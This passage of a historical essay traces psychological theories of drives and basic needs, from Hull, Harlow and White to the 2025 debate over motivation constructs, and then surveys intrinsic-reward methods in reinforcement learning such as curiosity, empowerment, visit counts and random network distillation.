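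Butler's own experiment, in which monkeys opened a door more often the longer they had been without a view, partly meets the demand for a cause that the experimenter can set. The work on light came closer to meeting it. Hours in the dark affected how often animals pressed a lever for light, and animals pressed less if they had just been exposed to an irregularly flashing light. Rats that could control the lighting in their cages gave themselves nearly the same amount of light each day. Butler compared this with the way the body regulates its physical needs, a comparison that occasional lever pressing alone could hardly have supported.

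In other experiments, animals that had spent their first months in darkness, or with very little to see, pressed for light at a very high rate. Secondary reinforcement is an unlikely explanation, because some of these animals had never seen anything and so could not have learned to associate light with the sight of food or other animals. However, the results do not show how an ordinary animal behaves, because months of darkness early in life may affect more than an animal's desire for light.

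Evidence from choice was harder to interpret. Butler describes experiments in which monkeys could look at either of two films with the same content. They looked at each about equally often, but watched longer when the film was in focus, in colour, brighter, the right way up or running at normal speed. Timing the looks therefore shows a preference that counting them does not. Both measures are valid, but a drive with a single strength ought to make them agree to some extent.

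If animals learn a new task to get something, that is good evidence that it is a reward. The rats that learned to tell black from white when the reward was time in a maze, for example, were doing more than reacting in a fixed way to being in it. But their learning does not show that they had needed a maze. Only the experiments on deprivation and satiation provide evidence about such a need, and most of the clear ones concerned light or a view. The evidence of this kind for manipulation was much weaker.

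Butler's examples came from separate experiments, and a better test would combine these measures. If hours in a bare box make a monkey open a door more often, press a lever more often for sounds and work harder at a new problem when the reward is a view, then one internal state, whose cause the experimenter set in advance, explains several results. If the hours affect only how often the monkey opens the door, a drive explains little more than the hours do.

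### Three questions for a list of motives

The dispute raises three questions about any list of motives. What qualifies a motive for the list? How can it be measured separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain? What result would lead its supporters to remove it?

One common rule was that a drive must come from a bodily shortage, and Zuckerman's *Theoretical Background* uses it to distinguish the older drives from curiosity. Sex has a good claim to be a drive, but it fits this rule no better than pain does. Young and Brown describe how Frank Beach castrated male rats that had been running to a receptive female. The rats gradually took longer to reach her and finally stopped mating, and many no longer left the starting box. With daily injections of testosterone, they ran faster again and showed more interest in her. Without the injections they lacked a hormone, but they were not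 short of anything they needed to stay alive. Sex qualifies as a drive because Beach could raise and lower it without having to infer its level from the behaviour he wanted to explain.

Hunger passes the same test because it can be measured by hours without food, and Butler's drive for light passes reasonably well. Berlyne's curiosity passes when the experimenter controls what the animal has seen or what odds a person has heard. Harlow's manipulation drive and White's effectance mostly fail because the main evidence for each is the activity it is supposed to explain. Hayes's experience-producing drives could pass if someone measured them in relatives or in selectively bred animals, but Hayes named no specific drive to measure.

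Researchers removed drives from the list less often than they added them. Myers and Miller came close to removing one in 1954, when they looked for a learned drive based on hunger and failed to find it, but their experiment was then used as evidence for an exploration drive. Hebb and Butler shortened the list by merging drives whose activities seemed alike, though nobody had tested whether those drives rose and fell together. Researchers had not agreed on what result would rule out a manipulation drive, so if monkeys had ignored Harlow's puzzles, he could have concluded that the puzzles were uninteresting.

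### Why psychologists gave up on general drive

The new drives harmed the concept, but critics made some of the most effective attacks on it without mentioning these additions. Edwin Guthrie, a rival of Hull's, saw no need for drives even in the familiar cases. He argued that a full bladder produces a persistent stimulus, and that we learn nothing more about that stimulus by calling it a drive. In 1958 William Estes argued that the stimuli of hunger and thirst work like any other stimuli and could explain, without a general energiser, which response an animal selects.

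Robert Bolles reviewed the concept in the same year and suspected that psychologists spoke of drive because they knew too little about the stimuli. On this view, a hungry rat runs to food because it has learned to run when it feels hungry. In its simplest form, this view predicts that a rat trained when slightly hungry and tested when very hungry will perform worse, because the internal cues have changed, whereas Hull expected the extra D to make it run faster. This argument concerned hunger, the best-supported drive, and did not depend on the experiments that gave monkeys puzzles.

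Hebb's arousal system seemed to save the concept of general drive by locating it in the brain. But Hebb doubted whether arousal was one uniform thing, partly because James Olds and Peter Milner had found that electrical stimulation of certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward, even though it relieves no bodily need. Young and Brown describe a hungry rat that received this stimulation on its way to food and stopped there instead of going on to eat. Rats also pressed a bar repeatedly to stimulate themselves, and quit promptly when the experimenter turned off the current.

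Drive reduction also had simpler exceptions. Rats work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but does not nourish them, and male rats find copulation rewarding even when the experimenter interrupts it. Hebb had cited both in 1955 as behaviour that secondary reward could not explain. Interrupted copulation is particularly hard to explain as drive reduction, because the rat's excitement has presumably risen. A defender of the theory could propose a drive for sweetness that saccharin reduces, but this would be adding a drive to save the theory, which Hull's followers had criticised Harlow for doing.

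Even for pain, where drive reduction should have been easiest to test, the experiments settled little. Several experimenters compared the effects of long and short shocks given to animals or people after the same warning signal. If relief from shock strengthens fear of the signal, a short shock should produce more fear, because the relief comes sooner. In 1954 Mowrer and Solomon found a hint of the opposite: rats that had received ten-second shocks seemed more afraid than rats that had received three-second shocks, though a difference that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Brown pointed out that even a clear difference in that direction would not refute Hull, since a longer shock may hurt more and its end may bring greater relief. Because the theory could explain either result, experimenters had little reason to keep testing it.

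Physiologists were meanwhile finding they could do without the word "drive". In 1963 O'Kelly reviewed the research on thirst and concluded that thirst was difficult to identify with any single event in the body. He thought the idea of the body restoring its balance was little help in studying how it regulates water. Researchers could study salt, hormones or the water content of the blood separately, and a general drive added nothing to their measurements.

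Incentive theory gave psychologists an alternative to drive. In this theory, an animal acts partly because of the reward it expects and how attractive that reward is. Hull and Spence had already represented this in 1951 with the quantity K. Paul Young then measured how attractive different tastes were to rats that had not been deprived. In 1963 he and Madsen gave rats brief choices between solutions of sugar and saccharin and mapped which mixtures they liked equally well. Experimenters could set the concentrations beforehand, so they could control incentives just as hunger researchers had controlled hours without food. Incentives could also explain why Butler's monkeys responded differently to a toy train and a bowl of fruit, with no need for a separate drive for each.

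Bolles argued at length against general drive in *Theory of Motivation* (1967), where he compared the concept to an old man who had led a useful life but whose productive days were nearly over. In 1972 he argued that animals learn what to expect from a situation and from their own actions, and that reinforcement does not simply stamp in responses. By the time he revised the book in 1975, Dalbir Bindra, at McGill, had proposed that incentives and the animal's bodily state act together to motivate it. Psychologists still cite both men on how motives work, for example in *The unboxing has already begun* (Custers, Eitam and Higgins, 2025).

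Brown's example suggests that the growing list alone could not have caused this decline. In 1961 he refused to admit an exploratory drive and still considered Hull's D the most useful theory available. Others could have done the same, but they would still have had to answer the arguments of Guthrie, Estes and Bolles. The findings on saccharin and brain stimulation would also have been a problem for a theory with only four needs.

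The experiments on exploration damaged the concept of drive more than the names psychologists gave to their results. Zuckerman counts the idea of a primary curiosity drive among three lines of theory that together challenged drive reduction in the 1950s. Well-fed animals that learned when the only reward was a view were a problem for Hull's theory whether or not anyone called their motive a drive. But naming a drive for each kind of result made the concept harder to defend. Drive had an advantage over instinct because an experimenter could produce hunger before seeing the rat eat. Once an animal's interest in a puzzle or a window was enough to establish a drive, a critic could fairly ask how drives improved on McDougall's instincts.

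## Lists of psychological needs and the dispute of 2025

After psychologists gave up general drive, they continued to study curiosity and competence, mostly as forms of intrinsic motivation, which is doing something for its own sake rather than for a separate outcome. In 1971 the American psychologist Edward Deci published an experiment on how payment affects this motivation. Over three sessions, 24 students worked with a set of blocks that fit together into many shapes. In the second session, Deci paid half of them a dollar for each shape they completed. During every session he left each student alone for eight minutes, free to read a magazine or do anything else, and secretly timed how long the student kept working with the blocks.

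The unpaid students spent about 214 seconds on it in the first session and 242 in the third. The paid students' time fell from 248 seconds to 199 once the payments had stopped. With only twelve students in each group, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. But Deci had a comparison group that never received a reward, whereas Harlow had given food to all his monkeys. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 similar experiments and concluded that people who expect payment for an interesting task usually spend less time on it afterwards.

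### Three needs, and the rule for admitting a fourth

Deci and Ryan, his colleague at the University of Rochester, explained such results with self-determination theory, which names three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the sense of acting willingly, competence the sense of being effective at what one does, and relatedness the sense of being close to other people. On this theory, payment can make a puzzle less attractive because the student begins to feel he is doing it for the money, which reduces his sense of autonomy. Praise can make it more attractive by increasing his sense of competence.

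Deci and Ryan's idea of competence comes from White's effectance, but they changed what it means to put a motive on a list. Hull had defined a need as a bodily condition that could stir an animal to act, whereas Deci and Ryan define it as something people must have to flourish, whether or not they want it. Curiosity is therefore not on their list, and they treat it as something people naturally show when their surroundings support their needs.

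Maarten Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Bart Soenens set out the criteria for a basic need in *Basic psychological need theory* (2020). The need has to be psychological, not bodily. Satisfying it must contribute to well-being, and frustrating it must do harm. It must be part of human nature and matter to everyone, whatever their culture. It must also be distinct from the other needs and not just a reaction to the frustration of one of them.

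Psychologists had already begun comparing candidate needs. In 2001 Kennon Sheldon, Andrew Elliot and two colleagues reported three studies of ten possible needs, including security, self-esteem, money, popularity and pleasurable stimulation. They asked students in the United States and South Korea to describe the most satisfying event of a recent period, then rate how strongly they had felt each of the ten. Autonomy, competence and relatedness were consistently among the top four, and self-esteem was also important. Money and popularity mattered much less. Memories of good events are not quite the evidence the theory requires, since someone might need security badly and notice it only when it is missing. The researchers partly dealt with this by also asking about unsatisfying events, and found a broadly similar pattern.

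Novelty has been a candidate since 2016, when David González-Cutre and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure how far people's lives satisfy a need for it. They found that novelty was statistically separable from the three established needs and argued that it deserved further study as a fourth. Vansteenkiste and colleagues discussed novelty in 2020 but did not add it to the list. New activities often let people choose for themselves or become good at something, so supporters of novelty have to show that a lack of it does harm that a lack of autonomy or competence does not explain. White had avoided this problem by making novelty a condition of effectance, not a separate motive.

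Beneficence, the sense of doing good for others, had stronger support within the theory. In 2020 Ryan and Frank Martela reported that people who felt they were helping others had greater well-being, even after they controlled for the three needs. But frustrated beneficence did not separately predict ill-being, so they classed beneficence as something that improves people's lives without being a basic need.

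### Sixteen desires from a questionnaire

Steven Reiss of Ohio State University thought three needs were far too few, and that intrinsic motivation was not a single thing. He and Susan Havercamp collected more than 300 statements about what people want for its own sake, and asked some 2,500 people how far each applied to them. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements people tend to accept or reject together. For example, if people who say they love learning also tend to say they enjoy thinking about hard questions, both statements may reflect one desire.

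Their 1998 paper reported fifteen such groups, and Reiss later added a sixteenth. The final list consists of power, independence, curiosity, acceptance, order, saving, honour, idealism, social contact, family, status, vengeance, romance, eating, physical activity and tranquillity. Like McDougall's list, it includes curiosity alongside eating. It does not include competence, although Reiss described efficacy as the feeling people get from satisfying the desire for power.

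Factor analysis is a better way to divide motives than sorting them by the apparatus used to study them, but it can only group the statements that someone has put into the questionnaire. It also detects only desires that differ in strength from person to person. If everyone wanted company equally, their answers would not vary and the analysis would not find a desire for company. It also doesn't show that two activities in the same group rise and fall together within one person.

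Deci and Ryan's three needs and Reiss's sixteen desires are therefore counts of different things. Deci and Ryan wanted to know what everyone must have to do well, while Reiss wanted to know how people differ in what they want. Someone with no desire for vengeance, one of Reiss's sixteen, is probably no worse off for lacking it.

### The black box

Murayama and Jach (2024), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, argued that motives of this kind had "burgeoned" in psychology. Besides the three needs, they mentioned a need to belong, a desire for status, and motives for achievement, self-affirmation and self-enhancement. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article in volume 48 (2025), with 25 commentaries and a reply. Their main example was the need for competence, because it is so widely accepted. A Google Scholar search for that need in September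 2023 returned 19,800 results.

Murayama and Jach object that attributing exploration to a basic need to master the environment does not explain what the need is or how it produces exploration. The need is a black box that generates the behaviour, and we would still have to explain what drives it. They think the main danger is that the explanation sounds complete, so researchers stop looking for the mechanism. It sounds complete partly because it resembles explaining eating by hunger, which leads people to assume that a need for competence has an equally clear bodily cause.

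They distinguish this from the older charge of circular explanation, which they do not think applies. Someone who infers a need for competence from seeing people explore can then predict that those people will also seek feedback or persist at difficult problems. This is a fair defence against Brown's criticism of the exploratory drive, but only if the predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong, which those made from White's concept of effectance seldom were.

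The black box also makes needs hard to define. Suppose researchers want to know whether satisfying pupils' need for competence improves their marks in mathematics. Pupils who feel competent also tend to have high self-esteem, so the researchers might hold self-esteem constant. But if self-esteem is part of feeling competent, holding it constant removes some of the effect they are trying to measure. Statistics cannot settle whether it is, since researchers can show that two questionnaires measure somewhat different things and still be unable to say how the two motives differ.

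### Competence without a need for competence

Murayama and Jach propose that psychologists look instead for the mental processes that produce the behaviour. They illustrate this with Murayama's 2022 model of how people seek information. In this model, a person notices a gap in her knowledge and estimates how rewarding it would be to fill it. If the expected reward is high enough, she looks for the answer. Finding it is rewarding, so she values that sort of information more in future. The answer also adds to her knowledge and makes her aware of further gaps, which starts the process again.

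Someone who looks up a bird in her garden and learns that it is a migrant can then wonder where it spends the winter, a question she could not have asked before. To an observer, she seems to have a need for competence, or curiosity, or a lasting interest in birds. But the model contains no need for competence. Murayama and Jach conclude that the need is a pattern people notice in behaviour and experience, and then name as if it were the cause.

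The model explains two of the need's supposed effects differently, so it does more than rename the need. In this model, people explore because information is rewarding, and they stay with a subject for years because knowledge keeps creating new questions. A researcher could test the second claim by teaching some people a few facts about a topic and seeing whether they then ask more about it than people who weren't taught them. Berlyne similarly found that people were most curious about the animals they knew best.

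Murayama and Jach also reinterpret the questionnaires. They suggest that each question may record a different process, such as noticing gaps or enjoying answers, and that each process may affect pupils' marks directly. Psychologists usually infer instead that the need for competence raised the marks when pupils who score high for it do better. If Murayama and Jach are right, the total score would help predict marks without measuring any single cause, much as a general fitness score can help predict who will win a race.

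### Can a motive be a cause?

In *Motivational constructs*, Scarantino (2025) defends the view that motives are real causes. He points out that scientists often infer something unseen between a cause and its effect, as biologists did when they proposed genes. He adopts the view that one thing causes another if changing the first is an effective way to change the second. Making someone thirsty leads her to drink more, and altering her need for competence changes how much she explores. The need for competence would still have this effect even if it consisted entirely of a process that seeks rewarding information.

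Scarantino also argues that Murayama and Jach's reasoning would rule out too many causes. If a lower-level process deprives a motive of its causal power, then brain cells deprive that process of its power, and in the end only subatomic particles cause anything. He has his own objection to the need for competence, which is that it is too broad. Psychologists use it to explain both a student trying out university courses and a rat exploring a maze. He allows that both may be learning from reward, but thinks the detailed processes behind them are very different.

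In their reply, Murayama and Jach accept that motives help psychologists to generalise, but deny that experiments have shown them to be causes. Researchers can train teachers to give pupils more choice and measure the effect on the pupils, but this does not show that the training worked by satisfying a need for autonomy. The training may also have changed the pupils' mood or made the lessons better.

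This answers Scarantino's example but not his general argument. An experimenter can be fairly sure that withholding water changes thirst, but nobody has an equally reliable way to change competence and nothing else. That is a reason to doubt what we know about competence, but not a reason to think that a motive made up of smaller processes can never be a cause. A thermostat, for example, is made up entirely of parts and still turns on the heating.

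Jurjako (2025), in *Higher-order motivational constructs as personal-level fictions*, questions whether the black box is a problem. He relies on philosophers' distinction between personal and subpersonal explanation. If we ask why a woman is learning the piano, a personal explanation gives her reasons, for example that she wants to be good at something. A subpersonal explanation describes the processes in her brain that make such reasons effective. Someone who then asks for the subpersonal explanation has changed the question and has not shown that the personal explanation was incomplete.

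Jurjako also finds a tension in the article, which describes motives as emergent properties of mental processes, which would make them real, but also as interpretations of behaviour that people mistake for causes, which would not. He suggests that Murayama and Jach should call motives useful fictions, like the equator or the average person, and they agreed. The concession makes their position clearer but has a drawback. No experiment could show that the equator is wrong, and if the need for competence is a fiction in the same sense, psychologists can ask only whether it is convenient.

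### Had the unpacking already begun?

Several commentators replied that psychologists had been studying the processes behind motivation for decades. Custers and colleagues complained that Murayama and Jach concentrate on drive theory and overlook the incentive theory that replaced it in the 1970s and 1980s. In later versions of incentive theory, something in the surroundings brings a goal to mind, and the person's needs affect how valuable the goal seems at that moment. A need therefore changes how strongly a person responds to what is already there, rather than starting behaviour itself. Hunger, for example, makes the smell of bread more attractive.

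Their most relevant example for the history of competence is the control of movement. When people move, the brain predicts what they will see and feel as a result. Baruch Eitam and his colleagues found that both healthy adults and people with depression come to favour movements whose effects they can predict, even when those movements bring no other benefit. They later found the same in mice. White had supposed that having an effect is satisfying in itself but could not say how an animal registers that it has had one. A successful prediction may be one way, and an experimenter can disrupt the prediction, for instance by delaying the effect.

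Murayama and Jach replied that incentive theory still leaves too much out, because saying that people pursue what they value describes what they do but not how they do it. They compare this to knowing that someone can multiply without knowing whether she uses repeated addition or splits the numbers into parts. Repeated addition should take her longer when the multiplier is larger, so we can find out by timing her. They want theories of motivation at this level of detail, though they credit incentive theory with laying the foundation for later models of learning from reward. They admit that their own model is also unfinished by this standard, since it does not specify how a person detects a gap in her knowledge or calculates what filling it would be worth.

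### Several smaller boxes

This admission gives some support to Ozgan and Allen (2025), who argue in their commentary *Motivational whack-a-mole* that the proposal might exchange one large black box for several smaller ones. A reward for information replaces the need for competence, but we can still ask why information is rewarding. Ozgan and Allen think the mistake is to assume that something has to set behaviour going. They argue that living things are always active, so a theory of motivation has to explain only why an organism does one thing and not another. Hebb reasoned similarly about nerve cells until the isolation experiment at McGill changed his mind.

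André and Baumeister (2025), in *Motivation needs cognition but is not just about cognition*, object more concretely that a gap in knowledge is not enough to make people curious. We know that we do not know the telephone numbers of distant strangers, yet we have no wish to learn them. The model does not specify which gaps do make people curious. They also doubt that the model could extend to other motives, since couples do not usually have sex to fill a gap in their knowledge. Murayama and Jach had never claimed that it could, and had offered the model only as an example. They replied that researchers were beginning to use simulations to work out why some information appeals to people and some does not.

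The boxes do get smaller, which is useful if researchers can study them separately. They can vary how uncertain someone is while keeping the topic the same, as Berlyne did with his literary quotations, or vary how much that person already knows. Nobody could vary the need for competence so precisely. However, Murayama and Jach concede that their model contains something much like a motive to seek rewarding information, and that a theorist can easily make a model reproduce any behaviour by adding a bonus for it. A bonus for exploring would amount to an exploratory drive expressed mathematically.

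### How the three needs compare with the drives

André and Baumeister remark that psychologists have long had competing lists of motives "with no strong method for evaluating such lists". Self-determination theory has a published rule for what counts as a need, whereas Harlow and Montgomery had none for the drives they proposed. But the rule concerns what is good for people, not what motivates them. Some bodily needs affect health but hardly alter behaviour, and people might likewise suffer from a lack of competence without being driven to explore. Evidence that competence is good for children therefore does not answer White's question of why a baby bangs a rattle.

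The theory also allows psychologists to measure a need separately from what it is supposed to explain, though not as cleanly as they measure hunger. They ask people how capable they feel and, separately, how well their lives are going, but someone in a good mood may give cheerful answers to both. Experimenters can avoid this problem by telling some people, chosen at random, that they have done well on a task and measuring how long they continue with it. As with the training for teachers, though, praise may change more than a person's sense of competence.

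Finding people who did just as well without one of the three needs would count against the theory and give a reason to remove that need from the list. In 2015 Beiwen Chen and colleagues looked for such people among 1,051 young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, those who felt more autonomous, competent and close to others reported greater well-being, and those who felt these needs were frustrated reported more symptoms of ill-being. This was true even of people who said they had little desire to have the need met. The results could have contradicted the theory but did not, although most of the participants were students and all of them reported on themselves.

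## Intrinsic rewards in reinforcement learning, 1991 to 2026

Researchers in artificial intelligence add the kind of bonus that Murayama and Jach were wary of to get programs to explore. Since 1991 they have proposed many such bonuses, under names such as curiosity, novelty, surprise and empowerment, some of them based on ideas from the psychologists of the 1950s.

The bonuses belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. In a video game, the reward may be the points it has just scored. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its present and future rewards:

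return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value.

An agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. The simplest remedy, epsilon-greedy exploration, makes it choose a random action some small fraction of the time. This seldom works in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key before scoring anything. An intrinsic reward gives the agent something to work for in the meantime:

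total reward = task reward + weight × intrinsic reward

The environment supplies the task reward, while the agent computes the intrinsic reward itself. The designer chooses the weight on the intrinsic reward, which determines how much exploring counts relative to the task.

A reward for novelty is more like food than hunger, so it is not quite a drive. In *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, Baldassarre (2019) lists three functions of motivation: selecting behaviour, supplying energy for it and producing signals for learning. His review covers selection and learning but not energy, which was the only function of Hull's general drive.

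### Curiosity as a number

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, proposed two versions of artificial curiosity in 1991. In both, the agent has a model that predicts what it will observe next. In one version, the reward is the prediction error:

intrinsic reward = distance between prediction and observation

The agent then goes where its model is wrong, and what it observes there helps correct the model. As the predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on.

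Schmidhuber's other version rewards learning progress:

intrinsic reward = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose a robot estimates a 0.5 probability that a switch will turn on a light. The light comes on, so the robot's error is 0.5. If it then raises its estimate to 0.8, its error for the same event falls to 0.2, and it gets a reward of 0.3 for the improvement. Once it is nearly certain about the switch, it can get almost no further reward from it.

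An agent rewarded for prediction error seeks uncertainty, while one rewarded for learning progress tries to reduce it. Rewarding learning progress is therefore closer to Berlyne's early theory, in which curiosity was unpleasant and relieving it was the reward.

In 2004 Satinder Singh, Andrew Barto and Nuttapong Chentanez used an intrinsic reward to teach an agent skills. They put it in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that controlled music, and a toy monkey. When the agent caused an unexpected change in light or sound, it received:

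intrinsic reward = τ × (1 − p)

Here τ is a constant and p is the probability that the agent's model had given to the result. An event with a probability of 0.1 earns 0.9τ, and one with a probability of 0.9 earns 0.1τ. The agent also began learning a skill to reproduce each such event. It learned to work the light first and later combined its simple skills to make the monkey cry out, which required the bell, the music and darkness. In a companion paper the same year, the three researchers cited White's argument that animals become competent through this kind of behaviour.

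But the programmers had decided that changes in light and sound would interest the agent. Light was a reward for the agent, as it was for Kish's mice, which pressed a lever for it, but in the agent's case the reason was known.

### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions could affect what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define it in terms of mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another:

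empowerment = max I(action; later observation)

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among its actions. If each action leads with certainty to a different result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results. An agent in an open room that can stay still or step in any of four directions has five possible results, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. At the end of a corridor, where it can only stay or step back, its empowerment is 1 bit, and in a locked box, where it can only stay, it is 0 bits. Empowerment is also 0 bits if the agent's actions move it at random, because its choice of action doesn't affect where it goes.

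Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as an attempt to unify several "seemingly disparate drives", including the wish for money, leadership of a gang and good health. White had similar hopes for effectance, but the empowerment formula yields definite predictions. For example, an experimenter can calculate before the agent moves that it should prefer the open room to the corridor.

Another difference is that effectance requires actual effects, while empowerment depends only on what the agent could do. A baby who holds a rattle and never shakes it loses no empowerment, but White would say she gets no feeling of efficacy.

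In Salge and colleagues' experiments, agents that sought empowerment rearranged a simulated world of blocks, and agents with different bodies produced different structures. When the world contained hazards, the agents acted first to survive and then to make more of the world accessible. The formula has no term for survival, but seeking empowerment favors it because an agent that no longer exists cannot affect anything.

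### Ten formulas and a rule

Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, reviewed the psychologists' theories and judged them "not operational and even sometimes inconsistent". In the later *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, they cite Harlow, Montgomery, White and Berlyne. They agree with White's criticisms of positing drives to explore and manipulate, an approach they call "drive naming".

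Oudeyer and Kaplan based their own definition on Berlyne's collative variables. They call an activity intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever that information means. By this definition, looking for surprising sounds can be intrinsically motivating for a robot, but looking for a charging point cannot, because that reward depends on a particular signal measuring energy.

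As a rule for admitting motives to a list, this excludes very little. Oudeyer and Kaplan give formulas for ten measures that satisfy it. These include three that use the prediction error E and constants C and k:

| Motivation | Intrinsic reward | What the agent seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive novelty | C × E | Whatever it predicts worst |
| Intermediate novelty | C × e^(−k(E − preferred error)²) | Whatever it predicts moderately badly |
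| Predictive familiarity | C / E | Whatever it predicts best |

A theorist can use these three formulas to account for an animal that approaches new things, one that avoids them and one that likes a little novelty. Oudeyer and Kaplan were mapping possible designs and did not suggest that any animal uses all three. A psychologist who wanted to explain behaviour with one of the formulas would have to choose it before seeing what the animal did.

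Like the theories of optimal arousal, the formula for intermediate novelty needs someone to supply the preferred level. Oudeyer and Kaplan point out that the designer would have to set this level by intuition, and that one level may not suit every situation. They preferred learning progress, which doesn't require a preset level. A robot makes no progress on what it already knows or cannot learn, so it concentrates on problems of moderate difficulty. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) used this idea to capture what they still called a "drive towards novel or curious situations". Ady and colleagues cite a robot dog that moved on by itself to progressively harder situations as one of the successes of machine curiosity.

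Other measures concern competence, and for these Oudeyer and Kaplan credit White, among others. The robot sets itself a goal, tries to reach it and measures how far it missed:

intrinsic reward = C × (previous miss − present miss)

A robot arm that misses a target by 10 centimetres and then by 6 earns a reward proportional to that 4-centimetre improvement. If it always hits the target, or never gets any closer, it earns nothing. This gives an agent a reason to prefer a challenge to an easy success, a preference that White's theory did not clearly explain.

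### Counts and networks for Atari games

In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues at Google DeepMind used visit counts to explore Atari games. The agent earns more in states it has seldom visited:

intrinsic reward = 1 / √N

Here N is the number of visits. A state earns 1 on its first visit, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth. But a game can show an enormous number of different screens, and an agent may never see exactly the same one twice. Bellemare's group therefore estimated a pseudo-count from a model that assigns a probability to each screen. If ρ is the probability of a screen and ρ′ is its probability after the model has seen that screen once more, then:

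pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If ρ is 0.04 and ρ′ is 0.0495, the pseudo-count is about 4, as it would be for a screen the agent had seen 4 times in 100. A small rise in probability therefore indicates a familiar screen, and a large rise indicates a new one.

The pseudo-count covers two of Berlyne's three measures of novelty: frequency and, through the model, resemblance. It leaves out the third, the time since the last visit, so it cannot reproduce the behaviour of Pavlov's dogs, which turned towards an old stimulus again after a day's rest.

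Deepak Pathak and colleagues at Berkeley returned to prediction error in 2017 with their intrinsic curiosity module. An agent that tries to predict every dot on a screen will make errors about clouds and other things that have nothing to do with it. Pathak's group therefore trained a network to look at two successive screens and work out which action the agent had taken between them. To do this, the network needs only the features of the screen that the agent's actions affect. A second network predicts those features, φ, and its error is the reward:

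intrinsic reward = ‖predicted φ − actual φ‖²

The module thus concerns the effects of the agent's own actions, as White's effectance did. But it rewards effects the agent fails to predict, whereas Eitam and his colleagues found that people and mice favour movements whose effects they can predict.

In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation, which does not predict the future at all. A network f with random, fixed settings turns each screen s into a list of numbers. A second network, g, learns to produce the same list from the same screen:

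intrinsic reward = ‖g(s) − f(s)‖²

The numbers have no meaning, but g reproduces them well for screens like those it was trained on and badly for others. Its error therefore indicates how unfamiliar a screen is.

By then many researchers were working on exploration without referring to the psychologists. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compares the bonuses from 2016 to 2018 and cites nothing by Harlow, Berlyne or White.

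### The noisy television

Suppose an agent that is rewarded for prediction error comes across a television showing random static. It can never predict the next picture, so its error stays high and it can earn more reward by watching the static than by exploring a building it would soon learn to predict. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

In 2018, Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents that relied on prediction error learned to reach the goal much more slowly with the television than without it.

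The intrinsic rewards differ in how well they cope with such noise:

| Intrinsic reward | Effect of a noisy television |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | Holds the agent, because the error never disappears |
| Learning progress | Soon loses its appeal, if the agent averages its errors over many similar cases |
| Empowerment | Has no appeal, because the agent's actions do not determine the picture |
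| Visit counts | Holds the agent if the model treats each picture as a new state |
| Curiosity module | Has little appeal, unless the agent can change the channel |
| Random network distillation | Loses its appeal as the pictures come to resemble earlier ones |

Learning progress avoids the problem only if the designer calculates it carefully. Oudeyer and Kaplan imagine a robot that watches a leaf blowing in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its prediction error drops sharply, so if the designer simply compared recent errors with earlier ones, the robot would seem to have learned a great deal. Schmidhuber avoided this by measuring the error twice for the same event.

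But his formula can also reward noise slightly. If a robot gives heads a probability of 0.5, sees heads and raises its estimate to 0.55, its error for that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.45. It gets a reward of 0.05, although it has learned nothing about the next toss. Oudeyer and his colleagues instead grouped similar situations and compared the average error in each group at different times. For a fair coin, this average hardly changes.

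The curiosity module ignores static that the agent cannot influence. But if the agent has a remote control, it can change the picture and still not predict it, so the module rewards the agent indefinitely for changing channels.

People do not behave like an agent rewarded simply for prediction error. Few choose to watch static, and Berlyne's subjects spent less time looking when complexity was extreme.

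### Do the bonuses help?

Intrinsic rewards are much easier to test than the drives psychologists proposed, because a programmer can set the weight of a reward to zero and run the same agent again. Psychologists could not remove a manipulation drive from a monkey to see what it would do without one.

In *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), agents given a bonus for prediction error learned significantly faster on 14 Atari games than agents that explored with epsilon-greedy. The bonus helped in a game where the player has to resurface in time. The model predicted the effects of resurfacing badly, so agents earned a bonus for trying it. In another case, the surroundings changed so drastically that the model predicted almost everything badly, so nearly every state earned the same bonus, which gave the agent no guidance.

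Scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* rose from about 6,600 points with pseudo-counts in 2016 to about 14,000 in 2018. But researchers had changed the learning algorithm and the length of training as well as the exploration bonus. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) separated these influences by adding each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, and training it on 200 million frames of each game.

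The bonuses helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Pseudo-counts and the newer random network distillation both reached about 5,000 points, while epsilon-greedy did poorly and the curiosity module did only slightly better. In six other games known for difficult exploration, the bonuses made no visible difference, except in *Gravitar*, where epsilon-greedy did significantly better.

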